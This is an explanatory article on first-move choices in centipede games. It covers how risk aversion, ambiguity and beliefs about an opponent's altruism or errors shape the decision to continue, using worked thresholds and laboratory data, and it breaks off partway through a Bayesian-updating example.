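# Risk attitudes and beliefs about an opponent's rationality as drivers of first-move choices in sequential games

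## The choice between stopping and continuing

A sequential game is an interaction in which the players move in turn and each player's payoff depends on what the others do. It has perfect information when every player can see all the earlier moves before choosing, as in chess. In some of these games, the player whose turn it is can either stop, which ends the game and fixes a known payoff for everyone, or continue, which hands the next decision to the other player, whose choice may lead to a better or worse payoff.

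Economists and psychologists have run such games in laboratories since the early 1990s, paying particular attention to the opening move. The first mover has not yet seen the opponent do anything, so the decision depends on the player's own willingness to take risks and a guess about whether the opponent is rational, generous, set on a fixed plan, or careless.

### A game with three decisions

In *Epistemic Experiments*, Healy (2024) paid participants at Ohio State University to play a game of this kind with six decisions. A short version with only the first three decisions shows the structure. If Player 1 stops at once, Player 1 receives $12 and Player 2 receives $9, written (12, 9). If Player 1 continues, Player 2 can stop at (11, 15). If Player 2 continues too, Player 1 can stop at (17, 14) or continue, which ends the short version at (16, 20). Healy's full game had three more decisions,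 with payoffs rising to (27, 24).

This is a small centipede game. A player who stops gets $1 more than if they continue and the opponent stops at the next turn ($12 against $11 for Player 1, $15 against $14 for Player 2). But if the opponent also continues, the player can end up with $5 more than by stopping.

A node is a point at which a player has to choose. A player's first decision node is the first one at which that player chooses, so Player 2's is node 2. A strategy is a complete plan, with a choice for each of the player's nodes. Player 1 chooses at nodes 1 and 3 and therefore has four strategies. One of them is "stop at node 1, continue at node 3", which looks odd because stopping at node 1 means that node 3 is never reached.

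In the formal theory, a payoff is a utility, a number that reflects the player's attitude to gambles and everything the player cares about in an outcome, including any concern for the other person. In the laboratory, payoffs are dollars, which is what the word means from here on. Much of the difficulty in interpreting these experiments comes from the difference between dollars and utility.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by switching while the others keep theirs. In 1965, Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter notion, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to also form a Nash equilibrium in the part of the game that starts at each node, including nodes that play never reaches. If Player 1 adopts the odd plan above and Player 2 plans to stop at node 2, neither can gain by switching, so their plans form a Nash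 equilibrium. This equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because at node 3 Player 1 would give up $17 for $16.

### Solving the game from the end

Backward induction finds the subgame-perfect equilibrium by starting at the last node and assuming that every later choice will be rational.

1. At node 3, Player 1 chooses between $17 and $16, and stops.
2. At node 2, Player 2 can stop for $15. Continuing leads to node 3, where Player 1 will stop and leave Player 2 with $14. Player 2 stops.
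3. At node 1, Player 1 can stop for $12. Continuing leads to node 2, where Player 2 will stop and leave Player 1 with $11. Player 1 stops.

So the game ends at the first move with payoffs of (12, 9), although both players would have received $5 more at (17, 14), two moves later. Adding nodes does not prevent this. *Rationalizing Irrational Beliefs* (Dunbar, Tu and colleagues, 2006) gives the general pattern. Let *a* and *b* be the two players' payoffs, with a subscript for the node at which the game ends. If *a*₁ > *a*₂, *a*₃ > *a*₄ and so on for Player 1, and *b*₂ > *b*₃, *b*₄ > *b*₅ and so on for Player 2, then both players stop at every opportunity in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

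Attitudes to risk play no part in this argument, because every step compares two certain amounts, and anyone who prefers more money to less will rank $12 above $11. A player's attitude to risk matters only when the player is unsure what the opponent will do.

The certainty depends on demanding assumptions. Both players must care only about their own money and choose the larger sum at every node. Player 2 must expect Player 1 to do so at node 3, and Player 1 must expect Player 2 to expect it. In Healy's six-node game, the same reasoning takes five layers of belief about belief. Theorists usually assume all these layers at once and call this common knowledge of rationality, which means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that this condition yields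 the backward-induction outcome in any game of perfect information. For the centipede game, he showed in *On the Centipede Game* (1998) that a weaker condition is enough, namely common knowledge at the start that everyone will choose rationally at the nodes that play actually reaches.

The economist Ken Binmore has argued that rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward-induction strategies after someone has left the predicted path. If Player 2 gets to move, Player 1 has already done something that the theory rules out, and Player 2 may reasonably try to infer the plan behind it, which game theorists call forward induction.

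### Rosenthal's doubt

Rosenthal (1981), who introduced the game in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, did not believe the prediction either. He argued that a player should treat the opponent's move as the outcome of a chance device, and continue when the expected utility of doing so exceeds the utility of the sure payoff from stopping. Binmore named the game the "centipede" in 1987, with a 100-node version in mind, according to *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

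Rosenthal began with an even simpler case, in which Player 1 can take *x* dollars or leave the decision to Player 2. Player 2 then chooses between nothing for either of them and an outcome that gives Player 1 a million dollars and Player 2 one dollar. If Player 1 were certain that Player 2 prefers a dollar to nothing and will act on that preference, Player 1 would turn down any *x* below a million. Rosenthal asked people what *x* would make them indifferent between taking the money and leaving the decision to Player 2. Even when he told them that Player 2 was "a very sensible person", they always named a figure below a million.

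He gave several reasons why a player might expect departures from backward induction. The opponent might make a mistake, decide that a full analysis is not worth the effort, or have a different idea of what is rational. A player might also know that the real situation is less clear than the formal game and adjust the calculation intuitively.

Small doubts of this sort can add up. Rosenthal supposed that a player picks the better of two moves with probability 0.5 + 0.4*D*, up to a maximum of 1, where *D* is the difference in utility between the moves, and that everyone knows this. In his game the difference at the last node was 1, so the last mover continues with probability 0.1. This raises the value of continuing one node earlier to 7.3, against 8 for stopping, so the probability of continuing there is 0.22. One node further back it is about 0.36, and it reaches 1 before the calculation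 gets back to the first node. Rosenthal conceded that the specific formula might be hard to believe, but the compounding requires only that mistakes that lose more utility are sufficiently rarer than those that lose less, and that the players know this about each other.

### What first movers do

When the total at stake grows from node to node, most first movers continue. Hu and colleagues had 192 participants play six different centipede games of six nodes each. In the four games with a growing total, between 2% and 9% of matches ended at the first node when participants moved one after another. The other two games kept the total constant, so one player's gain was the other's loss, and there the first mover stopped in 37% and 79% of matches. In the last round of Healy's game with the payoffs above, nobody stopped at any of the first three nodes. Dunbar and colleagues report that in Richard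 McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's 1992 experiment, the first on the game, first movers stopped at the first node 15% of the time in the high-stakes version and as little as 0.7% of the time elsewhere.

The share of games that end at the first step is sometimes higher. In *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*, Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) ran an online six-step game in which the total grew as play continued. In one version, pairs who continued to the end received equal shares. In that version, 30% of games ended at the first step in round one and 15% in round two. Under backward induction, all games would end at the first step in both rounds.

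### Three unknowns behind one move

Explaining why first movers continue is much harder. The move depends on what Player 1 wants, how much risk Player 1 will accept, and what Player 1 expects of Player 2. An experimenter who records only the move observes none of these directly.

A Player 1 who would happily give up $1 so that the other person gets $6 more prefers (11, 15) to (12, 9) and will continue even if Player 2 is certain to stop. This choice involves neither a gamble on the opponent nor a mistake in backward induction. In Healy's terms, such a person is not playing a centipede game, because the dollar amounts do not describe the player's preferences.

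Suppose Player 1 cares only about money and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that Player 2 will continue. Continuing then pays $11 with probability 0.8 and $17 with probability 0.2, an average of $12.20, while stopping pays a certain $12. A risk-neutral player continues, but a risk-averse player may well stop. If the chance is only one in ten, the average drops to $11.60, and even the risk-neutral player stops. An observer who sees Player 1 stop therefore cannot tell whether the reason is dislike of risk or doubt that Player 2 will continue. Seeing Player 1 continue is no more informative, since the player could be an altruist, someone who likes risk, or a risk-averse person who is nearly sure that Player 2 will continue.

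In symbols, let *p* be the probability that Player 1 assigns to Player 2 continuing, and let *u* be the utility that Player 1 attaches to money. A selfish Player 1 who plans to stop at node 3 continues at node 1 when

*p* · *u*(17) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(11) > *u*(12).

We can infer from the choice which side of the inequality is larger, but not *p* or the shape of *u*, which represents the player's attitude to risk. If *u* also depends on the opponent's money, that dependence is a third unknown.

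In the online experiment, more people continued in the second round, and Saponara and colleagues suggested that a cooperative first round had nudged them towards a "more optimistic or risk-taking attitude". Optimism would be a change in belief and risk-taking a change in risk attitude, and the choices fit either. Preferences remain relevant too. On a separate task about sharing money, participants who continued at least once scored somewhat more prosocial than those who never did, but in the version with the equal split a good number of self-interested participants also continued.

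Weibull (2000) argued in *Testing game theory* that experimenters who say they have refuted subgame perfection have usually refuted a combination of hypotheses about preferences, rationality and knowledge. He counted five in a two-move game in which a proposer offers either an equal split or a 90/10 split and a responder can reject the unequal one. The hypotheses are that the responder prefers a small share to nothing and acts on that preference, and that the proposer knows both of these things, prefers the 90% share, and acts accordingly. If people offer equal splits, any of the five could be false.

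Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler (2026), in *Off-Path Beliefs*, argued that departures from theory in centipede and similar games are hard to distinguish from the effects of altruism, social norms, risk attitudes or reputation building. They had participants choose between two sums of money with no opponent involved, and participants took the smaller sum 2.37% of the time. Carelessness alone is therefore unlikely to explain why more than nine in ten first movers continue, although a centipede game is harder than choosing the larger of two sums.

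Many researchers avoid this problem by making an assumption about one of the unknowns. *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data* (Aguirregabiria and Xie, 2016) describes two common approaches. Some researchers set utility equal to money and infer beliefs from the choices, while others assume that beliefs are correct and infer the attitude to risk. Dunbar and colleagues, who noted that many different beliefs could produce the same observed strategy, fixed both unknowns by giving each player a set degree of risk aversion and beliefs that matched the opponents' actual play. The accuracy of the results depends on these assumptions. If a researcher treats risk-averse players as risk neutral, their caution will appear in the results as pessimism about the opponent. Castillo, Cross and Freer credit Charles Manski with showing that choices alone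 cannot identify people's decision rules separately from their beliefs.

A better approach is to change something that affects only one of the unknowns. Aguirregabiria and Xie, who study simultaneous-move games, propose keeping a player's own payoffs fixed across several games while varying the opponent's. A selfish player's utilities then stay the same, so any change in the player's choices must come from a change in beliefs. This reveals how beliefs differ between games. To identify the beliefs themselves and the utility function, the researcher needs something more, such as the assumption that beliefs are correct in two of the games. The method also fails for players who care what the opponent earns, because changing the opponent's payoffs changes these players' utilities as well as their beliefs.

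## How risk aversion and belief combine in one decision

A little algebra separates the two influences. Let *S* be the amount a player gets by stopping now. Let *L* be the lower amount they get if they continue and the opponent stops at the next turn, and *H* the higher amount they get if the opponent continues and they then stop themselves. With *p* and *u* as before, a selfish player should continue when

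*p* · *u*(*H*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*L*) > *u*(*S*).

Subtracting *u*(*L*) from both sides and dividing by *u*(*H*) − *u*(*L*) turns this into *p* > *p*∗, where

*p*∗ = [*u*(*S*) − *u*(*L*)] / [*u*(*H*) − *u*(*L*)].

This is the belief threshold, the lowest probability of the opponent continuing that makes continuing worthwhile. It measures how far the utility of the sure payoff lies along the scale from *u*(*L*) to *u*(*H*). If stopping secures most of the possible gain in utility, the player needs to be very confident that the opponent will continue in order to continue.

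The player's belief about the opponent is *p*, and risk attitude affects the decision only through the threshold *p*∗, which does not depend on *p*. At the first move of Healy's game, *S*, *L* and *H* are $12, $11 and $17, so the threshold is 1/6 for a risk-neutral player. It is higher for a more risk-averse player, because concave utility puts the middle payoff closer to the top of the utility scale between *L* and *H*.

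The formula assumes that the player will stop at the next turn if the opponent continues. In a longer game the player could continue again, and would do so only if that looked better than taking *H*. This option can make continuing now more attractive but never less, so Healy treats his three-node calculation as approximate in the full game. Suppose a risk-neutral first mover thinks the opponent has an even chance of continuing at each of the opponent's next two turns. At node 3, continuing would bring $16 or $22, an average of $19, which is more than the $17 from stopping. Replacing 17 with 19 in the formula lowers the first-move threshold from 1/6 to 1/8.

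So *p*∗ is an upper limit on the probability a player needs to justify continuing. A selfish player whose belief is above *p*∗ should continue. A player who continues with a lower belief may simply be planning further ahead.

### Three sets of payoffs

Putting numbers on risk aversion requires a specific utility function. A common choice, which Georgalos (2019) uses in *Comparing Behavioural Models Using Data from Experimental Centipede Games*, is

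*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

The number *r* is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At *r* = 0, utility is linear and the player is risk neutral. Higher values mean more risk aversion. The formula does not work at *r* = 1, so the natural logarithm replaces it. Economists call this type of utility constant relative risk aversion because the player's attitude to gambling a given fraction of their money is the same however much they have.

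Multiplying all three payoffs by the same number therefore leaves the threshold unchanged. In the six-move game that Georgalos analyses, the total doubles at every node, and at node 5 the first mover can take $6.40 or continue and receive either $3.20 or $25.60. Those amounts are sixteen times $0.40, $0.20 and $1.60, so the threshold is the same for both sets.

The smaller amounts come from the experiment in McKelvey and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). In the four-move version, described in *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game* (2010), the first mover gets 40 cents by stopping immediately, or 20 cents by continuing if the opponent then stops. If the opponent also continues, the first mover can stop for $1.60.

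Two more examples come from Healy's experiments. At node 3 of the game in which continuing risks only $1, Player 1 chooses between a sure $17 and a gamble on $16 or $22. In another version, whoever stops takes nearly everything. The first mover can stop for $15 or continue. If she continues, she gets $1 if the opponent stops next and can stop for $19 if the opponent continues. The thresholds for the three sets of payoffs are as follows.

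| *S*, *L*, *H* | Linear utility (*r* = 0) | *r* = 0.5 | Logarithmic utility (*r* = 1) | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17, $16, $22 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| $0.40, $0.20, $1.60 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| $15, $1, $19 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The thresholds in the linear column are 1/6, 0.20/1.40 and 14/18. For logarithmic utility, the threshold is ln(*S*/*L*) / ln(*H*/*L*), so it depends only on the ratios between payoffs. In McKelvey and Palfrey's game, the player's 40 cents would fall to 20 cents if the opponent stopped and rise to $1.60 if the opponent continued, so the threshold is ln 2 / ln 8, or 1/3.

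Risk aversion barely matters in the first row because the payoffs are proportionally close. With logarithmic utility, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount the player already has from the game. A dollar is therefore worth about 73% as much at $22 as at $16, and the utility curve is almost straight over that range. By contrast, the value of extra money falls to an eighth between 20 cents and $1.60, and to a nineteenth between $1 and $19.

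In the third row, the required probability that the opponent continues rises from 0.78 to 0.92. This is a smaller rise than in the second row, but only because probabilities cannot go above 1. A risk-neutral player in the winner-take-all game can tolerate a 22% chance that the opponent stops next, while a player with logarithmic utility can tolerate only 8%. The required odds roughly triple in both games, from 3.5 to 1 up to about 11.5 to 1 in the winner-take-all game and from 1 to 6 up to 1 to 2 in McKelvey and Palfrey's game.

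Le Coq, Tremewan and Wagner point out in *Social Centipedes* that when payoffs grow exponentially, players should stop only if they are confident enough that their partner will stop at the next node. With McKelvey and Palfrey's payoffs, a selfish, risk-neutral player must be at least 86% sure of this before stopping, while a risk-averse player with logarithmic utility needs to be only 67% sure.

An experiment can detect risk aversion only if some players' beliefs fall between the two thresholds. In McKelvey and Palfrey's game, a player who gives the opponent a 25% chance of continuing should continue if risk neutral and stop if utility is logarithmic. In the $17 game, this difference in utility changes the choice only for players with beliefs between 0.17 and 0.19, and there may be very few of them. If behaviour in that game varies a lot from person to person, beliefs or concern for the other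 player are more likely explanations than ordinary differences in risk aversion. Healy uses the same threshold to measure how wide a range of beliefs favours continuing.

All this assumes that people judge the game's payoffs separately from the rest of their money. If a player with logarithmic utility mentally adds the payoffs to $100 already in their pocket, the winner-take-all threshold drops from 0.92 to 0.79, almost the risk-neutral figure. Risk aversion over such small sums therefore depends on this separation. Georgalos cites earlier work by Goeree, Holt and colleagues that found moderate risk aversion in games, so many participants do seem to judge the payoffs separately.

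### The opponent's attitude to risk

So far *p* has been a number the player has in mind before the game starts. But the opponent often faces a gamble too, so a player who thinks about the opponent's choice has to guess how the opponent feels about risk (the attributed risk attitude).

Ghosh, Heifetz and colleagues (2017) built such a case into their experiment in *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* Participants played against a computer in Marble Drop, where players open trapdoors to steer a marble towards bins holding their payoffs. This was the second experiment in a series, and the researchers had changed the payoffs because participants in the first might have based their choices on simple differences in expected winnings.

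At the first decision node, the participant can stop and get 2 marbles. If the participant continues, the computer can stop, which leaves the participant with 1 marble, or continue, which lets the participant reach 4. The computer is choosing between a sure 3 marbles and a final move by the participant that gives the computer either 1 or 6.

Ghosh and colleagues considered a participant who is puzzled by the computer's opening move. The participant might suppose that the computer thinks they are equally likely to choose either of their final moves. This is quite reasonable in two of the games, where the participant gets 4 marbles from either final move and so has no selfish reason to prefer one.

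For the computer, the even gamble on 1 or 6 averages 3.5 marbles, slightly better than the sure 3. A risk-neutral computer would continue. With constant relative risk aversion, the point of indifference solves

3^(1 − *r*) = ½ · 1^(1 − *r*) + ½ · 6^(1 − *r*),

which gives an *r* of about 0.48. Above that level the computer should stop. At *r* = 0.5, for instance, the gamble is worth the same as a sure 2.97 marbles, just short of 3. With logarithmic utility it is worth only 2.45.

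The researchers programmed the computer to play a best response to a plan it assumed the participant would follow, and they told participants so. They did not say which plan, or how the computer would evaluate gambles. A participant who thought the program treated the plan as uncertain therefore had to guess how it would handle risk.

That guess determines *p*. If the participant is certain that the computer's *r* is below 0.48, *p* is 1, and if certain that it is above, *p* is 0. A participant who is unsure should set *p* to the probability that the computer's *r* is below 0.48. The more risk averse the participant thinks the computer is, the lower the expected chance that it will continue.

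The participant's own attitude to risk sets the threshold against which their belief is compared. With payoffs of 2, 1 and 4, the threshold is 0.33 under linear utility, 0.41 at *r* = 0.5 and 0.50 under logarithmic utility. Suppose two participants both think there is a 40% chance that the computer's *r* is below 0.48. The risk-neutral participant needs 0.33 and continues, while the one with logarithmic utility needs 0.50 and stops. Both would continue if their estimate were 60%, and both would stop if it were 20%.

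Risk-averse participants need a higher chance of a good outcome before they will continue, and participants who think the computer is risk-averse expect a lower chance of one. Both effects make stopping more likely, so they are hard to tell apart from the first move alone. For example, a cautious participant who thinks the computer is bold can make the same choice as a bold participant who thinks it is cautious.

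Separating risk aversion from belief is harder still if people assume that others are like themselves. A risk-neutral participant who projects this attitude onto an undecided computer expects it to continue, and so continues, while a participant with logarithmic utility who projects theirs expects it to stop, and so stops. People who project in this way switch from continuing to stopping at *r* = 0.48, the computer's point of indifference. Their own threshold doesn't affect their choice, because they are certain what the computer will do. An experimenter would see risk-averse people stop and risk-tolerant people continue, and could easily attribute the difference to dislike of the gamble, although it came entirely from their expectations about the computer.

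The computer should continue if it believes its chance of getting 6 marbles is above 0.40 under linear utility, or above 0.61 under logarithmic utility. If the participant supposes that the computer believes this chance is 0.70, the computer should continue under either utility. At 0.30, it should stop under either. The risk attitude that the participant attributes to the computer matters only if the supposed belief is between 0.40 and 0.61, so the participant's *p* also depends on a guess about what the computer believes.

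Ghosh and colleagues chose the payoffs so that a mildly risk-averse participant who thought the computer equally likely to make either move would have no strong preference based on expected winnings. Such a participant is exactly indifferent only with logarithmic utility, which makes an even gamble on 1 or 4 marbles worth the same as a sure 2. A less risk-averse participant still has a reason to continue. At *r* = 0.5 the gamble is worth 2.25 marbles, an advantage of about 94 cents, since the researchers paid €3.75 per marble in one randomly chosen game.

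### When the player does not know the odds

A risk-averse player dislikes a gamble even when its odds are known. In a game against another person, the player doesn't know the odds, and many people dislike that too. Economists call situations with unknown probabilities ambiguous, and they call the dislike of such situations ambiguity aversion.

In the standard illustration, from Daniel Ellsberg (1961), one urn contains equal numbers of red and green balls, and another contains red and green balls in unknown proportions. People tend to prefer betting on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single belief about the second urn can justify this, because if red seems to have less than an even chance there, green must have more. Risk aversion cannot explain it either, since the prizes are the same for both urns.

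Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2017) applied the idea to the centipede game in *Ambiguity and the Centipede Game*. In their model a player has a best guess about the opponent, expressed as ordinary probabilities, but does not fully trust it. The player values a strategy at

(1 − *δ*) · (expected utility under the best guess) + *δ* · [*α* · (worst utility) + (1 − *α*) · (best utility)].

Here *δ* is the degree of ambiguity, from 0 (full trust in the guess) to 1 (no trust), and *α* is the player's pessimism about what the guess leaves open. The player is as ambiguity averse as the model permits when *α* = 1 and welcomes ambiguity when *α* = 0. For values of *α* in between, the player gives extra weight to both the best and the worst outcome.

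In the two-move decision, the only effect is to replace *p* with a decision weight,

*w* = (1 − *δ*) · *p* + *δ* · (1 − *α*),

and the player continues when *w* is greater than *p*∗. Take a fully pessimistic player with *δ* = 0.5, so that *w* is half of *p*. The belief needed to continue then doubles. In McKelvey and Palfrey's game it goes from 0.14 to 0.29 under linear utility and from 0.33 to 0.67 under logarithmic utility. In the winner-take-all game no belief is high enough, because *w* cannot exceed 0.5 and the threshold is 0.78.

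With *α* also at 0.5, the weight is 0.25 plus half of *p*. A risk-neutral player in McKelvey and Palfrey's game should then continue even if their best guess is that the opponent will certainly stop, because 0.25 is above the threshold of 0.14. In the winner-take-all game, the same player should stop even if their best guess is that the opponent will certainly continue, because the weight reaches only 0.75, which is below that game's threshold. Ambiguity can therefore favor continuing when the threshold is low and stopping when it is high, even if the player's best guess and attitude to risk stay the same.

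Eichberger and colleagues worked out full equilibria for a game played with coins. At each turn, a player can either keep a two-pound coin and end the game, or take two one-pound coins, keep one and give the other to the opponent. At the first node, the payoffs *S*, *L* and *H* are £2, £1 and £4. With payoffs measured in pounds, the threshold is 1/3 at every node before the last. If *δ*(1 − *α*) is above 1/3, the players continue until the final node, because the extra weight on the best outcome is enough by itself to make continuing worthwhile. If *α* is above 2/3, they stop at every node.

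The second condition does not depend on *δ* because, in the model, a player abandons the best guess entirely when the opponent continues against all expectation, and *δ* rises to 1. The weight on the best outcome is then 1 − *α*, which is below 1/3 when *α* is above 2/3.

When neither condition holds, the players are uncertain about each other in equilibrium and the game ends at one of the last three nodes. Eichberger and colleagues cite an experiment by Kilka and Weber that estimated both *δ* and *α* at about one half, and neither condition holds at those values. The model rules out cooperation that breaks down in the middle of a long game, but Eichberger and colleagues note that a four-move game is too short to test this prediction.

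In the coin game all the players are selfish, so optimism has to be what keeps the game going. *Altruism and Ambiguity in the Centipede game* (Elmshauser, 2022) lets players differ in both altruism and attitude to ambiguity. The version that best fitted the experimental data had about 90% ambiguity-averse players and 10% altruistic ones. This does not contradict Eichberger and colleagues, since altruists can also keep the game going. But Elmshauser inferred the percentages from choices in the game and did not measure attitudes to ambiguity separately, so these estimates depend on the model being right.

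Experiments on other games suggest that ambiguity about people matters. Kelsey and Le Roux concluded in *Strategic ambiguity and decision-making* that ambiguity has a bigger impact in games than in individual decisions about balls and urns. In an earlier coordination game, participants quite often chose an option that was safe from ambiguity even though the standard equilibrium never includes it (Kelsey and Roux 2015, *An experimental study on the effect of ambiguity in a coordination game*).

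However, Cornand and co-authors found that most participants were pessimistic in games where an action pays more when others take it too, and optimistic in games where it pays less. Preferences for or against strategic uncertainty itself were spread around zero, so the effect is not a uniform dislike of depending on others. Continuing in a centipede game pays more if the opponent also continues, which would put it with the games where people were pessimistic. But the experiment used a stag-hunt game and a market-entry game, so the result may not carry over.

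Asking players for their thresholds may not avoid these problems, because the answers could reflect more than risk aversion. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser used this method in a trust game where the first mover could take €10 or let a second mover choose whether the first mover got €15 or €8. They asked first movers how likely the second mover would have to be to choose the €15 outcome for them to take the chance. A selfish first mover should answer 0.29 under linear utility and 0.35 under logarithmic utility. People set a higher minimum when a person would decide the outcome than when a chance device would, and Bohnet and Zeckhauser attributed the difference to a dislike of betrayal.

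Bohnet and Zeckhauser reasoned that ambiguity could not affect the answers, since a threshold expresses a preference and should not depend on how trustworthy people actually are. *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion* (Li, Turmunkh and Wakker, 2020) disputes this reasoning, which works only if participants consider each possible share of trustworthy partners in isolation, as someone who maximises expected utility would. But participants name their minimum before they learn the actual share, and they may well think about the whole uncertain situation at once. The paper constructs numerical examples in which ambiguity attitudes alone produce Bohnet and Zeckhauser's pattern.

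Their own experiment used matching probabilities. A matching probability is the known chance of winning a prize that a person finds as attractive as winning the same prize if some event happens. If a person finds a bet on the opponent continuing and a bet on the opponent stopping each as good as a 40% lottery, the two matching probabilities add up to only 80%. The shortfall from 100% reveals ambiguity aversion, whatever the person's attitude to known risks.

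With this control, Li and colleagues found no betrayal aversion. But people became less sensitive to how likely a good outcome was when it depended on another player's strategic choice. They preferred to bet on nature when good outcomes were likely, and on other people's trustworthiness when good outcomes were unlikely. This resembles the case above where *δ* and *α* were both one half and the weight moved towards the middle whatever the player believed.

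A matching probability for "the opponent will continue" corresponds to the decision weight *w*, not to *p*. If the player has the same attitude to ambiguity in the bet and in the game, comparing the matching probability with *p*∗ should still predict the move. But a low matching probability does not show whether the player expects the opponent to stop or just dislikes ambiguity.

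## Beliefs that the opponent is altruistic, committed or prone to error

A selfish player continues only if the opponent seems likely enough to continue too. Backward induction gives no reason to expect this, so the player must have some doubt that the opponent is selfish and rational. The opponent might be an altruistic type, who prefers to continue because the other player's gain outweighs their own loss, or a committed type, who follows a fixed plan, such as always continuing, regardless of the payoffs. The opponent might also make mistakes or fail to look far enough ahead to see why stopping is better.

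The four-move game that McKelvey and Palfrey used in 1992 is useful for comparing these doubts. In dollars, with Player 1's payoff first, stopping at nodes 1 to 4 gives (0.40, 0.10), (0.20, 0.80), (1.60, 0.40) and (0.80, 3.20). If nobody stops, the payoffs are (6.40, 1.60).

At the last node, Player 2 can continue at a cost of $1.60, which gives Player 1 another $5.60. Player 2 will continue if they value a dollar for Player 1 at more than about 29 cents of their own money. The ratio of cost to gain is the same at every earlier node if the opponent stops next, so a player this altruistic continues at every node, whatever they expect the opponent to do. With these payoffs, such an altruist behaves the same as someone committed to always continuing.

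Suppose a selfish Player 1 thinks that a share *r* of opponents always continue and that the rest stop at node 2. An opponent who continues at node 2 must then be in the first group, so Player 1 can safely continue to the end for $6.40. If instead all opponents are equally careless and continue with the same probability at each turn, one continuation does not help Player 1 predict the next. The lowest probability that justifies continuing at node 1 is quite different in the two cases.

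| What Player 1 believes | Linear utility | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| Some opponents always continue, the rest stop at once | 3% | 20% |
| Every opponent continues by mistake with this probability at each turn | 14% | 33% |

A risk-neutral Player 1 who believes the opponent has a 10% chance of continuing at node 2 should continue if the opponent would do so out of altruism and stop if the opponent would do so by mistake. The best first move therefore depends on why the opponent might continue as well as how likely that is.

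When the doubts are larger, this difference doesn't show in Player 1's plan. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2010), in *Level-k Analysis of Experimental Centipede Games*, point out that a Player 1 who expects Player 2 to choose at random should plan never to stop, and so should one who is sure that Player 2 is an altruist.

### The 1992 experiment

McKelvey and Palfrey ran seven sessions with students from Caltech and Pasadena City College. Three sessions used the four-move game, three used a six-move version, and the seventh used the four-move game with all payoffs multiplied by four. In the six-move version, the payoffs kept growing until node 6, where Player 2 could stop and receive $12.80 or continue, which gave Player 1 $25.60 and Player 2 $6.40. Participants kept the same role for nine or ten games and never met the same opponent twice. They therefore could not carry a reputation from one opponent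 to the next, although they could still try to influence an opponent within a game.

The table shows how many games reached each node and how often the player there stopped.

| Node | Four-move: games reaching it | Four-move: stopped | Six-move: games reaching it | Six-move: stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 281 | 7% | 281 | 1% |
| 2 | 261 | 38% | 279 | 6% |
| 3 | 161 | 65% | 261 | 21% |
| 4 | 57 | 75% | 205 | 53% |
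| 5 | – | – | 97 | 73% |
| 6 | – | – | 26 | 85% |

The counts come from McKelvey and Palfrey's 2015 erratum to a later paper on the same data, and the percentages follow from the counts. (For node 5 the erratum prints 53%, apparently a repeat of the figure for node 4.)

Most first movers in the four-move game continued, which was a good bet. Of their opponents, 62% then continued too, far above the 14% that makes continuing worthwhile for a risk-neutral player and the 33% that does so for a player with logarithmic utility. Only 25% of the opponents who reached node 4 continued there, which is enough to justify continuing at node 3 for a risk-neutral player but not for one with logarithmic utility. The 65% who stopped at node 3 may have disliked the risk or underestimated how likely their opponents were to continue.

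Beliefs about the opponent cannot explain why a player continues at the last node, because nobody moves afterwards. Fourteen of the 57 players who reached node 4 of the four-move game still continued. They were altruistic, committed or mistaken, but we cannot tell which from the move alone.

Individual players differed a lot. According to *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, only one of the 138 participants stopped at every opportunity, and nine never stopped. Behaviour also changed with experience. In *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Games*, Ho and Su (2010) report that nobody stopped at the first node in the first round of the four-move game, but 10% did in the last. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) found the same shift towards stopping immediately, at a somewhat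 faster pace.

With the payoffs multiplied by four, first movers stopped 15% of the time, about twice as often as in the ordinary version. Constant relative risk aversion cannot explain the increase, because the belief threshold does not change when all payoffs grow in proportion. The simple altruism described above cannot explain it either, since the ratio of cost to gain stays at 29 cents per dollar. Fewer mistakes at higher stakes would explain it, because first movers would have less reason to continue in the hope that the opponent errs. But one session is weak evidence for any explanation, and Kawagoe and Takizawa left this version out of their analysis because it had so few observations.

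### How a small share of altruists can change everyone's play

McKelvey and Palfrey explained their results with a model in which each player thinks there is a small chance that the opponent is an altruist who always continues. Everyone else is selfish. A player who sees the opponent continue should then revise that belief using Bayes' rule. If *r* is the prior probability that the opponent is an altruist, and *q* is the probability that a selfish opponent would have stopped, the belief after a continuation is

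*r* / [*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)].

The numerator is the chance of meeting an altruist, who always continues. The denominator adds the chance of meeting a selfish player who continues.

If a player starts with a 5% belief that the opponent is an altruist who always continues, and half of selfish players would have stopped, then seeing the opponent continue raises that belief to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5), or 9.5%. If all selfish players would have continued, the belief stays at 5%, because both types make the same move. If all selfish players would have stopped, it rises to 100%.

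The value of *q* therefore matters a great deal, and it depends on what selfish players expect others to infer. The six-move game with 5% altruists illustrates this dependence. If we ignore errors for now and assume that utility equals dollars, the threshold is 1/7 at every node except the last.

1. At node 6, a selfish Player 2 stops.
2. At node 5, a selfish Player 1 should continue only if the probability that Player 2 is an altruist is at least 1/7.
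3. At node 4, selfish Player 2s cannot all stop. If they did, a continuation would prove altruism, Player 1 would continue at node 5, and any selfish Player 2 would do better by continuing. They cannot all continue either, because Player 1's belief would then stay at 5%, Player 1 would stop, and Player 2 would regret having continued.
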